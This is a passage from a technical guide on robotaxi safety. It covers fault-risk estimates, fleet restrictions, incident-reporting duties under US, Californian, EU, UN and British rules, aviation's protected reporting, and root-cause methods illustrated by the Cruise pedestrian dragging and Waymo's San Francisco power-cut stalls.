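The 1 in 50 is the least reliable number in the calculation, since it usually comes from a simulation or an expert's guess. If it were 1 in 500, the chance of an injury if the fleet continues unchanged would fall from 20% to about 2%. If the event rate is based on a single event, the true rate could be nearly five times the estimate, which would raise the 20% to 66%. The fleet drives another 2 million km in less than three days, so the developer could soon estimate the rate more precisely, but continuing to drive exposes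 the public to the fault.

Grounding the fleet also carries risk. If human drivers took over all 22.5 million km at the average American rate, the expected number of deaths would be about 0.19. That is close to the 0.225 injuries the developer is trying to prevent, and a death is worse than most injuries. However, the comparison is valid only if robotaxis would otherwise cause no deaths, which no fleet has shown, and if city trips are as deadly as average American driving. It also leaves out the option of avoiding only some areas, which in this example removes 80% of the added risk while most of the service continues. Grounding makes more sense when nobody can say where or when the fault will appear, or when one failure could affect hundreds of cars at once.

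A partial restriction works only if it covers the conditions that trigger the fault, and the developer may have to guess these from very few events. If a tenth of the fleet's driving is in rain, a fault unrelated to rain has a 10% chance of producing a single event there by coincidence. The chance that three out of three events would all fall in the rain is only 1 in 1,000, so after three such events the developer could reasonably stop service in the rain and continue in dry weather. After only one event, a broader restriction is safer, and the developer can relax it as evidence comes in.

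The developer should also decide in advance what would show that the restriction has failed. If avoiding certain areas removes 80% of the events in the example, the fleet should have two or three more in 30 days. The chance of six or more would be only about 3%, so a sixth event is good reason to tighten the restriction at once, even if nobody has found the cause.

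## Which incidents must be reported to authorities

A developer may have to report an incident to a regulator while it is deciding whether to restrict its fleet. The law usually requires a report only after a crash, as in US federal rules. California also requires reports of a few kinds of harmless event, and the European Union's rules for approving driverless vehicles come closest to the engineering definition of an incident.

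Suppose an empty robotaxi turns the wrong way into a one-way street, drives 100 metres and turns off without meeting anyone or hitting anything. This is an incident under UL 4600 if the developer's safety case claims that the car obeys traffic law.

### The American crash order

NHTSA has required crash reports from automated-vehicle companies since 2021. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies to named manufacturers and operators and covers both driverless systems and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises.

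The order applies to a *crash*, meaning a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automation must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. The company must report a crash even if the automated vehicle hits nothing itself, for example if it brakes for no reason and the car behind swerves into a third car. The company does not have to report the wrong-way turn, because it involved no impact.

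The company has five calendar days to report a crash if somebody died or went to hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag went off. For driverless vehicles, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away. The company must report other driverless crashes by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, it must report only if the driverless vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object.

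That last condition lets some relevant crashes go unreported. If a robotaxi brakes for an imaginary obstacle and the car behind runs into it, causing $800 of damage, the company does not have to report the crash. The order also requires reports of some crashes that are not incidents in the engineering sense. When a driver runs a red light and hits a correctly driven robotaxi, the robotaxi company must file a report within five days if either car needs a tow.

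The five-day reporting period starts when the company receives notice of the crash, which can come from a news story or a lawsuit that the company has not verified. Late, incomplete or untruthful reporting can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

In 2026 NHTSA consulted on the order, received 14 comments and decided to keep it unchanged. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains the decision and asks the White House budget office for a three-year extension of the data collection. The agency had also planned to propose a rule that would make the order permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*.

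### Safety defects

American law has a second reporting duty that doesn't depend on a crash. A manufacturer that determines that its vehicles have a safety-related defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and recall them. One such recall happened because robotaxis had passed stopped school buses.

A single wrong-way turn rarely amounts to a defect. But if engineers trace it to a map-processing error that reversed the direction of 300 one-way streets, the company has good reason to conclude that there is a defect, and the five-day reporting period starts when it reaches that conclusion. A company that closes the event as an oddity never reaches that conclusion. The duty to report therefore depends on how well the company investigates, which is a reason to record the event in the first place.

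NHTSA can act without waiting for the company. The crash order states that the agency considers information about non-crash incidents and may open defect investigations based on it. But the agency first has to hear about an incident, perhaps from a passenger's video or a complaint.

### California

*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), summarises the new rules the department adopted on 28 April 2026 for companies with a state permit to test or deploy autonomous vehicles. For collisions, the state asks for the full federal report on the federal timetable. If NHTSA withdraws its order, companies must keep reporting to California under the June 2025 terms.

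Companies that deploy driverless vehicles also send a quarterly report on *immobilizations*, which are roughly cases where a driverless vehicle stops and needs somebody to intervene. Many of the street blockages in San Francisco would count, even though nobody was hurt. A second quarterly report gives the miles driven, so the DMV can calculate rates, which it can't do from the federal crash reports alone. According to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September 2026.

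A third report covers system failures that make a human take over. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes such a failure as a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from reliably performing its part of the driving. A car that takes a wrong turn because its designers overlooked an unusual sign has not malfunctioned in that sense. In deployment, the duty applies only to vehicles with a person ready to take over, so an empty robotaxi would not trigger a report even if it drove badly. Companies must also report test vehicles' braking events every month, but that duty ends when they move to a deployment permit, so the state stops collecting a possible early warning when the fleet starts to grow.

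The rules do cover the wrong-way turn if a police officer sees it, but on an empty street at night there may be no officer. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who observes an apparent traffic violation by an autonomous vehicle may issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous.

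Under the rules as adopted, the California DMV can also demand information about any incident after a credible report from an agency, a member of the public or a publicly accessible platform, which would include a video on social media. It can ask about every incident of the same type, the software version, the causes and the remedy. The company normally has a reasonable time to answer, but the DMV can shorten this if it suspects an imminent hazard, and the rules give running a red light as an example. A company that fails to answer can lose its permit.

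This power is broad, but the DMV can use it only if it knows what to ask about. A permit applicant certifies that its system is designed to obey traffic law within its ODD, with an exception for safety. The wrong-way turn is evidence against that certification, but the company need not disclose it until asked. The California Public Utilities Commission also regulates robotaxi companies, and the new rules do not change its separate requirements (Inside Global Tech, 2026).

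### The European Union and the United Nations

European authorities approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and they can make reporting a condition of approval. The European Commission did this for driverless vehicles in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. As adopted in 2022, the regulation distinguishes critical from non-critical *occurrences*. A critical occurrence is a collision that happens while the automated driving system is engaged and causes an injury needing medical attention, damage above a threshold or an air-bag deployment. The manufacturer must notify the authorities of critical occurrences without delay.

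Non-critical occurrences include faults and other circumstances that affected or may have affected the system's safety without causing an accident. An emergency manoeuvre that prevents a collision is one example. The manufacturer has a month to report specified occurrences that it needs to remedy, and it sends the approval authority a broader report every year. The wrong-way turn would probably belong in the yearly report and also need to be reported within a month if the manufacturer has to fix its cause.

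The yearly report must also show whether the vehicle performs in service as the manufacturer claimed before approval. This resembles the UL 4600 idea of checking field events against claims. However, the manufacturer decides which events were relevant to safety, and its records may omit a wrong turn that the software did not detect as an error.

The United Nations has now taken a similar approach. Its vehicle-regulation forum adopted an international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists it as number 185. Countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation before it takes effect, so this one could not take effect before late December 2026.

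UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system and continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road. A May 2026 list of open tasks on GlobalAutoRegs included the practical implementation of in-service monitoring, so two national authorities could at first interpret the same reporting duty differently. The United States is outside the treaty system that applies these regulations, so its own crash order will continue to govern there.

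### Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of its scheme depends on detailed regulations. Those regulations, and the conditions of each authorisation, will determine what companies must report and how quickly. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. Until then, passenger pilots can run under permits, which can carry their own reporting conditions.

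To be authorised under the Act, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally", and travelling legally requires an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A wrong-way turn is an infraction even if it harms no one, so it is relevant to whether the vehicle should keep its authorisation. The Act also makes it an offence for a company to withhold certain safety information or give false information. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk without assigning blame.

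### Definitions written for AI in general

In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, published definitions that cover all AI systems. It defines an *AI incident* as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of rights. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.

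Under the OECD's definitions, the wrong-way turn is an AI hazard, not an AI incident, because it harmed nobody. This can confuse safety engineers, who use "hazard" for a potential source of harm, such as a car travelling against the traffic, and "incident" for the event itself. Someone who combined an OECD-style database with a developer's log by matching the word "incident" would drop nearly all the harmless events. These definitions do not require anyone to report anything.

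The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report *serious incidents*. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads to death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Providers must generally report within 15 days, or 10 if somebody has died. Some cases, including disruption of critical infrastructure, have a two-day limit.

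These deadlines do not apply to the driving system of a type-approved car. Motor vehicles are among the products that keep their own safety legislation under the Act, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to them directly. The Commission must take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes future vehicle rules, but the duty to report serious incidents is not one of those requirements. Even if that duty did apply, the wrong-way turn would not meet the threshold.

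### The wrong-way turn under each regime

| Regime | Who reports, and when | Must the company report the turn? |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA crash order | Manufacturer or operator; five days, or the 15th of the next month | No, because there was no impact |
| US defect law | Manufacturer; five working days after determining that there is a safety defect | Only if it reveals such a defect |
| California, quarterly reports | Deployment permit holder; at the end of each quarter | No, unless the car gets stuck |
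| California, noncompliance notice | Manufacturer; 72 hours, or 24 for priority review | Only if an officer sees it and issues a notice |
| California, information request | Manufacturer; a reasonable time, or less if urgent | Only if the DMV asks |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted | Manufacturer; without delay, within a month, or yearly | Probably, in the yearly report or sooner |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Manufacturer; not yet in force in October 2026 | Not yet |
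| Britain's 2024 Act | Companies that later regulations or permits specify | Depends on those rules, though the turn is an infraction |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system; usually 15 days | No, and the duty does not cover type-approved cars |
| OECD definitions | Nobody | No, though it is an AI hazard |

### Why regulators keep triggers narrow

Regulators want to compare companies, which is hard under UL 4600 because each company's incident count depends on its own claims. Crashes are easier to define, but even the crash data contained basic errors. Companies sometimes reported a driverless system as Level 2, or a Level 2 system as driverless, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct this.

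California's experience with disengagements supports a narrower reporting trigger. Companies used to report every disengagement of their test vehicles, including those in which the driver took over only as a precaution. The DMV dropped these reports because they gave it little insight into safety and mixed real failures with precautionary takeovers. But the reports that replaced them omit events in which the software worked as designed and the design was wrong. These events are among the most useful for a safety case.

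Companies also object to the work of reporting. NHTSA originally required the most serious crashes to be reported within one day, which meant having staff available on weekends and holidays. It extended the deadline to five days because its follow-up often began several days after the report, and companies usually contacted it directly about major crashes. It also stopped requiring duplicate reports and monthly confirmations that a company had nothing to report. California still requires such confirmations, which help a regulator distinguish a company with no incidents to report from one that has stopped filing.

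After these changes, NHTSA estimates the total burden at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. That is a manageable load, equal to about ten full-time jobs spread over some 110 companies. Wider triggers would take more time. NHTSA expects about 5,425 driverless crash reports a year at two hours each. If companies also reported ten near-crashes for every crash, roughly the lower end of the ratio that Guo and colleagues found among human drivers, they would file another 54,250 reports and spend 108,500 more hours. At 15 minutes each, NHTSA's estimate for a simple report, reading them would occupy about seven analysts full time.

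The third objection concerns trade secrets. NHTSA publishes most of each crash report, but a company may ask it to withhold the software version, the narrative, and whether the vehicle was inside its ODD, which are some of the most informative fields for a safety engineer. If companies had to describe every harmless mistake in public, they would probably ask NHTSA to withhold more or write less revealing narratives.

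### The case for hearing earlier

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet makes one wrong-way turn a day and one in 200 of these turns ends in a collision. A regulator that receives reports only of crashes will wait 200 days on average for the first one, and there is a 61% chance that it will have received none after 100 days. A regulator that received reports of wrong-way turns would know about the problem in the first week.

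A developer could find all 100 turns in its own data, so this argument matters most when the developer hasn't looked for them or has decided they are unimportant. A regulator can also compare fleets. If three companies each see one odd failure at the same type of temporary traffic light, each may treat it as a fluke, and only someone with all three reports would notice the pattern.

Narrow triggers don't guarantee full reports either. In 2024, the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million after NHTSA found that its crash reports had omitted that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory incident reporting essential to NHTSA's work. When NHTSA narrowed the order in 2025, Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the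 new version for removing some reports and doing little about underreporting.

Regulators could get earlier warning without adopting each company's idea of "unexpected" by listing a few kinds of harmless event that every company must report. Wrong-way driving, entering a closed road and blocking an emergency vehicle would be obvious candidates. Aviation has had such a rule for years: American airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, if an airliner lands on the wrong runway or on a taxiway, even if nobody was hurt. This is the closest aviation equivalent of the wrong-way turn, and an airline doesn't have to consult its safety case to know that it must report the landing.

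### Aviation's protected reports

A list of reportable events covers only those that somebody anticipated. To learn about others, aviation relies on people to report voluntarily what they saw, including their own mistakes, and protects them when they do.

The American system grew out of an accident in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly at that stage. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

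The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA took over collecting the reports. Its analysts read them, sometimes call the reporter back, and remove names before sharing anything. The FAA may not use the reports to punish people, except where they concern accidents or crimes. Even if the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who broke the rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

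The European Union requires aviation staff to report listed kinds of occurrence within 72 hours, even if the occurrence was harmless, and bars employers from penalising staff for honest mistakes. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

Because volunteers choose what to report, the number of reports doesn't reliably measure how often something happens. The reports are more useful for finding problems that nobody was counting, which is where a developer's indicators are weakest.

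Robotaxi companies could copy part of this. A remote assistant or technician who has seen something odd could report it to an outside body, which would help with the fear of reporting described earlier. But an empty car has no pilot to file a report, and most of the evidence is in logs that the company owns. A closer model for sharing those logs is the programme in which American airlines pool flight-recorder data through an outside organisation, under rules that limit how the FAA can use the data against them. Anonymity would be harder to achieve for robotaxi companies than for airlines because there are fewer of them. If only two operate in a city, a description of the street and the car's behaviour may be enough to identify the company, even with its name removed.

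## Finding the causes of an incident

Companies' reports to regulators mostly describe what happened. To correct its safety case or its cars, a developer also has to find out why, and some of the evidence may be gone within days.

### The order of work

For the taxi that drove down the closed street, engineers would first copy the car's sensor recordings and logs before new data overwrite them. They would also save the exact versions of the driving software, trained models and map, the sensor calibration, and the messages between the car, the map service and the remote assistants. A fleet that updates its software every week may have replaced the relevant version before the investigation starts. Companies can neglect this step even after a serious crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) examined the published investigation of one such crash and found no mention of a methodical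 effort to preserve this evidence, beyond downloading data from the car.

Next, the engineers put everything on one timeline. The clocks in the car, the map service and the remote-assistance centre may differ by seconds, so the engineers have to align them. The timeline should show what the software detected, predicted and commanded, and what information existed elsewhere. If the city published the closure at 8.10 one morning and the taxi passed the sign at 9.40 the next, there were more than 25 hours to get the notice to the car.

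The engineers then replay the recording through the same software without changing anything. If the software drives past the sign again, they can use the replay to test possible causes. If it stops at the sign, the replay lacks something that mattered, perhaps the load on the computer or the order in which messages arrived, and experiments on it could mislead them.

Once the replay works, the engineers change one factor at a time in a simulated copy of the scene. Suppose the taxi stops when they stand the fallen sign upright, and also when they leave the sign on the ground but add the closure to the map. The taxi's failure to stop then depended on both the fallen sign and the late map. This test can fail when there are two faults and either would have been enough. If the software couldn't recognise the sign and would also have ignored it, correcting either fault alone changes nothing, and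 the engineers would wrongly rule out both. They then have to try combinations, and ten candidate factors make 45 pairs.

Finally, they ask which claim in the safety case was false and why reviewers had accepted it. "The item does not enter closed roads" was false, but it probably rested on a narrower claim, such as "closures reach the cars within an hour". Perhaps the evidence for that claim came from a month of weekday closures, and nobody asked about weekends. Investigators may be tempted to stop before this step. In *Achieving greater resilience to major events*, Taylor, Carhart and colleagues (2020) reviewed the investigations of 12 major events in industries such as nuclear power and transport, and noted that some investigators still stop at findings such as "procedures were not followed" without asking why.

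### Kinds of cause

Investigators can use a list of cause types to check that they haven't settled too early on the type they know best. Any of the causes below could have led the taxi into the closed street.

| Kind of cause | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Component fault | Water in a connector cuts off the front camera | The log shows the camera dropping out |
| Software defect | The map service discards closures that have no end date | The closure reached the service but not the cars |
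| Specification gap | No requirement covers temporary closures | The software recognised the sign and drove on |
| Performance limit | The camera cannot make out the sign against low sun | The taxi stops for the same sign at midday |
| Missing training data | The perception model has seen few folding signs | It misses folding signs in good light too |
| False assumption about the environment | The developer assumed that crews always tell the city about closures | The city's list has no entry |
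| Operating error | A remote assistant tells the car to continue | The assistance log contains the instruction |
| Organisational failure | Managers cut the weekend map shift despite warnings | Staff had reported late closures for months |

More than one row will often apply. For example, a software defect may have reached the road because managers cut short a review. Correcting only the defect leaves the next one just as likely to get through.

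The cause of an incident may also lie outside the component that misbehaves. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites two studies of bugs in robotic software. Garcia and colleagues sorted 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, into 13 root causes. Timperley and colleagues studied 221 bugs in seven robotics systems and found that failures often involved several communicating components, even when programmers could fix the bug in a single file.

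### Why-Because Analysis and CAST

A common way to look for deeper causes is to keep asking why. The taxi entered the street because its map did not show the closure, the map did not show it because an upload had failed, and nobody noticed the failure because nobody monitored uploads. This method is quick, but it finds only one chain of causes. An engineer who started from the fallen sign would have ended at the training data instead, and each engineer might stop at a cause their own team could fix.

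Peter Ladkin, an accident analysis specialist, developed Why-Because Analysis with colleagues in the 1990s to make this reasoning easier to check. The analyst lists the relevant events and conditions and tests them in pairs. For a possible cause A and an effect B, the analyst asks whether B would still have happened without A, with everything else as similar as possible. If not, A is a necessary factor, and the analyst draws an arrow from A to B. The analyst then checks whether the factors with arrows to each effect were together enough to produce it. If they weren't, the analysis is missing at least one factor.

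The fallen sign and the late map both pass the first test. But if the taxi also drove past a digger and a row of barriers, the sign and the map are not enough to explain the drive. The graph must also include the software's failure to infer a closure from the visible roadworks. An engineer who only asked "why?" about the map would not have found this factor.

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which explains accidents as failures of control instead of chains of events. The analyst identifies the hazard and the safety constraint that failed, then draws the control structure that should have enforced it, from the car's software up through remote assistants and managers to regulators. For each part, the analyst works out its responsibilities, the information available to it, and why its actions seemed reasonable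 at the time. The analyst then looks for weaknesses in the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual change, and makes recommendations.

In the closed-street case, this might reveal that the map team accepted day-old closure data because other staff used to check every route by hand. When the fleet grew, those staff stopped checking and didn't tell the map team. No individual decision looks careless, so a search for somebody's mistake could easily miss the problem. Taylor and colleagues' review supports this wider approach, because it found that the 12 events shared organisational and cultural weaknesses and that their causes rarely formed a simple chain.

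A reviewer can dispute any particular arrow in a Why-Because graph, but the method's first test, like the one-factor replay, fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the incident. CAST has no comparable test of whether the analysis is complete, so the quality of the result depends more on the analyst. A developer could reasonably use Why-Because Analysis to explain the events on the street and CAST to find out why reviewers missed the problem.

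### The Cruise pedestrian dragging

The crash that Koopman examined was a loss event. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

An investigation commissioned by Cruise produced a law firm's report and a technical root-cause analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Both excluded safety engineering and operational safety practices. According to Koopman, the technical analysis found no hardware or software failure. The car had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and moved off to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash. A mapping error contributed to this movement. In ISO 21448's terms,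 these were functional insufficiencies.

| Technical finding | Safety-engineering question it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The car mistook a run-over for a side impact | Why could it move after hitting a possible pedestrian, before any person had looked? |
| The software lost track of the pedestrian before the impact | Why did it not assume that someone hit a few feet away was still nearby? |
| The car did not anticipate that she might enter its lane | Why did it speed up from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was crossing in front of it? |
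| A mapping error helped to start the pull-over | Why did safe behaviour after a crash depend on an accurate map? |
| No hardware or software failed | Which hazard or requirement had the developer overlooked? |

The law firm's report says that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan. The Nissan passes the Why-Because test, but so do other factors. The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, and according to the technical analysis, braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The robotaxi sent its braking command about half a second later.

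The dragging needs a separate analysis from the impact, because an investigator who treats them as one accident will tend to blame the Nissan for both. The robotaxi started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote assistants connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. If the robotaxi had waited for them, they could have kept it still.

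An analyst using CAST would also ask why an immediate pull-over had seemed like a good design. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen this design in response to criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic. If so, Cruise had reduced one kind of incident by making another more dangerous. The analyst would then examine how information moved through the company. The remote assistants saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps, yet about 20 minutes later Cruise's incident team classified the event as a minor collision, based on what the assistance centre had told it. The team raised the classification to a major crash with injury about two hours after the impact.

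Some Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect a car to track a pedestrian in such a crash. This may fairly describe what the software could do, but it doesn't justify leaving the hazard out of the safety case. Koopman worked only from the published reports, parts of which were heavily redacted, and he recommends assuming that they present Cruise as favourably as possible. His suggestion about the company's motives is therefore much less certain than the timeline.

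### When part of the system is learned

Failures are harder to investigate in software trained on data than in software written by hand, because investigators may not be able to reproduce them. As Koopman, Kane and Black point out, a perception model may detect a pedestrian in one image but miss the same pedestrian in another image that looks the same to human viewers. Some path planners also make partly random choices, which can make a failure hard to reproduce.

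One replay without a failure proves little, because the failure may be intermittent. If a failure appears in one replay out of 20 on average, engineers need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If they change something and then see no failure in 20 replays, the change may have had no effect, because there was a 36% chance of that result even without the change.

An explanation can also make sense to a person and be wrong about the model. Koopman, Kane and Black imagine software that has learned, from a coincidence in its training data, to use the colour of people's shirts to predict whether they will step into the road. If the software failed at dusk, an engineer watching the video would probably blame the poor light. If the team then retrained the model on more evening scenes, and these happened to include a wider range of shirt colours, the failure might disappear, which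 would seem to confirm the wrong diagnosis. The engineers could test the two explanations separately by changing only the light and then only the shirt, but they would first have to suspect that the shirt mattered.

*End-to-end* systems make the search harder still, because a single neural network turns camera images into a planned path and there may be no separate perception or prediction module for engineers to inspect. *CorrectAD* (2025) uses another AI model to diagnose failures. The model receives video from six viewpoints and the planned path, and classifies the cause of the collision as the foreground, the background or the weather. It gives a confidence score and then describes the specific factor. A developer could use these labels to sort many failures quickly. But the model is prompted to simulate the planner's decision-making, so its answer is a plausible account and not a test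 of the planner itself. The three categories also leave out causes such as a misaligned camera or a wrongly labelled training set.

### Automated diagnosis

Researchers are trying to automate more of the search for causes in modular systems. This is hard mainly because different causes can produce the same crash. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) gives the example of a car that fails to stop for a vehicle ahead. Its perception module may have missed the vehicle, or a badly configured control module may have failed to send the braking signal. The study finds that the leading causal tools look for the single most likely cause at a given moment, and it recommends more work on cases where several modules independently cause a violation.

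*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) presents HINT, a tool that sorts each anomaly into one of four types to try to avoid blaming whichever module looked abnormal first. If a camera module misses a parked van, that is a source fault. The prediction module then also leaves out the van, which is a propagated effect. Hard braking at the last moment is a compensatory response, and a brief error in the position of a distant cyclist may be incidental. A developer that counted only the hard braking might try to fix the braking, even though it worked correctly.

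Other tools differ in whether they re-run the event. ROCAS, an earlier tool, repeatedly re-runs a scenario while changing software and physical parameters, much like the one-factor test. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, which concerns heavy vehicles, proposes a workflow that uses only the recording of the incident. This helps when engineers can't reconstruct the scene, but it leaves them with a ranked list of hypotheses that they haven't tested by experiment. The paper evaluates its method on historical bugs, with the code restored to its state just before the fix. The correct answers are therefore known, which makes the test fair, but they are all changes to code. Success would be weak evidence that the method can find a false assumption or an organisational failure.

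*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends the formal theory of causation to inputs that vary by degree. Earlier measures of responsibility counted how many factors an analyst had to change to avoid a failure, so moving a pedestrian by 10 cm counted the same as moving the sun by 40 degrees. Yaacov and colleagues instead weight causes by the size of the change. They evaluated the method on neural driving controllers in two simulators, where analysts can vary inputs more freely than in a recording of a real street.

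*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) sets a practical standard for any such tool. An explanation should let engineers reproduce similar failures and prevent the original one with minimal changes. "Poor visibility" would probably fail the first requirement in the closed-street case, because the taxi stops for most signs even when visibility is poor. "A folding sign, lying flat, on a road that the map shows as open" is specific enough for engineers to test.

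### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic signals. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes. Early explanations differed. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the power cut had also knocked out mobile networks, and pointed to the risk of cars losing contact with remote staff. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars.

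In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can go, and wait for the answer. When requests surged, answers slowed and some cars stayed where they were. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the police, fire and emergency departments, contains city records. Together, the two filings give this timeline.

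| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 2.20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number |
| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
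| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis |

The backlog of requests explains what happened that evening better than the alternatives. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could usually handle them. A general loss of mobile contact is unlikely to have been the main cause, because remote staff were receiving too many requests, but it may have affected some cars. The backlog doesn't obviously explain the car at the substation, which was in the firefighters' way more than two and a half hours before the surge.

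Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company classed as needing outside help. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) later gave a figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which roughly matches the number of stops, not cars. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says that some stops were unrelated to dark signals and may have come from ordinary congestion. These causes are hard to separate because stalled cars also cause congestion. A commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is difficult to clear if remote assistance treats each car separately.

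Although Waymo does not put it this way, the assumption that failed was that remote staff would get few enough requests at once to answer them promptly. That is reasonable when cars meet unusual signals independently, but a single power cut makes hundreds of cars ask for help at the same time. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adjusting them to its current scale. The earlier successes supported the assumption for a smaller number of requests, and may have made it look safer than it was.

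It is still unclear how far short the staffing fell. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), which wants limits on robotaxi numbers, points out that Waymo did not disclose how many requests it received, how long the answers took or how many cars were waiting at intersections. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company employed 70 remote operators in March 2026 for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. If all 7,000 crossings took place between noon and 6 pm and each needed a one-minute check, an average of about 19 operators would have been busy at once. All 70 operators working together could have handled that average, but a single shift of 23 who also served other cities might not have. Without Waymo's figures, outsiders can't tell whether it had too few staff or an unusually sharp peak in requests.

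The telephone line for emergency services failed at the same time. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests had delayed these calls too, so reporting a stuck car took longer as more cars got stuck.

Waymo had a warning six months before the power cut. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the same line five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. If an investigation had asked at the time which claim this contradicted, it could have questioned the company's capacity to answer calls during an emergency. Waymo has since changed how its cars handle regional outages. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during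 December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager says that the cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals during these outages. The change fits the company's diagnosis of the backlog, but it would not by itself reduce the time dispatchers wait for an answer.

### When no cause turns up

Sometimes engineers can't find a convincing cause, perhaps because no replay reproduces the event. The event still contradicted a claim, so the developer should keep treating that claim as false and leave the incident open. The record should list the causes the engineers ruled out, the test that ruled out each one, and the causes that remain possible. Until they know more, the engineers should judge the risk by the worst plausible cause that remains.

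The developer can also prepare to collect more evidence from the next event. If the remaining explanations differ on what the camera recorded in the last second before the sign, the developer can have every car save that second at full resolution whenever it passes a work site. Searching older logs for the same pattern may also reveal cases that nobody noticed at the time.

A period without another incident is weak evidence that the problem has gone. By the rule of three, if an unexplained event happens once per 2 million km on average, the fleet would have to drive about 6 million km without another before the engineers could conclude that anything had changed. Any software update during that time would make the result harder to interpret. One unexplained incident may be bad luck, but a series of them suggests that the cars record too little. One of the meta-SPIs therefore tracks inconclusive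 analyses.

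## Whether to revise the safety case or change the system

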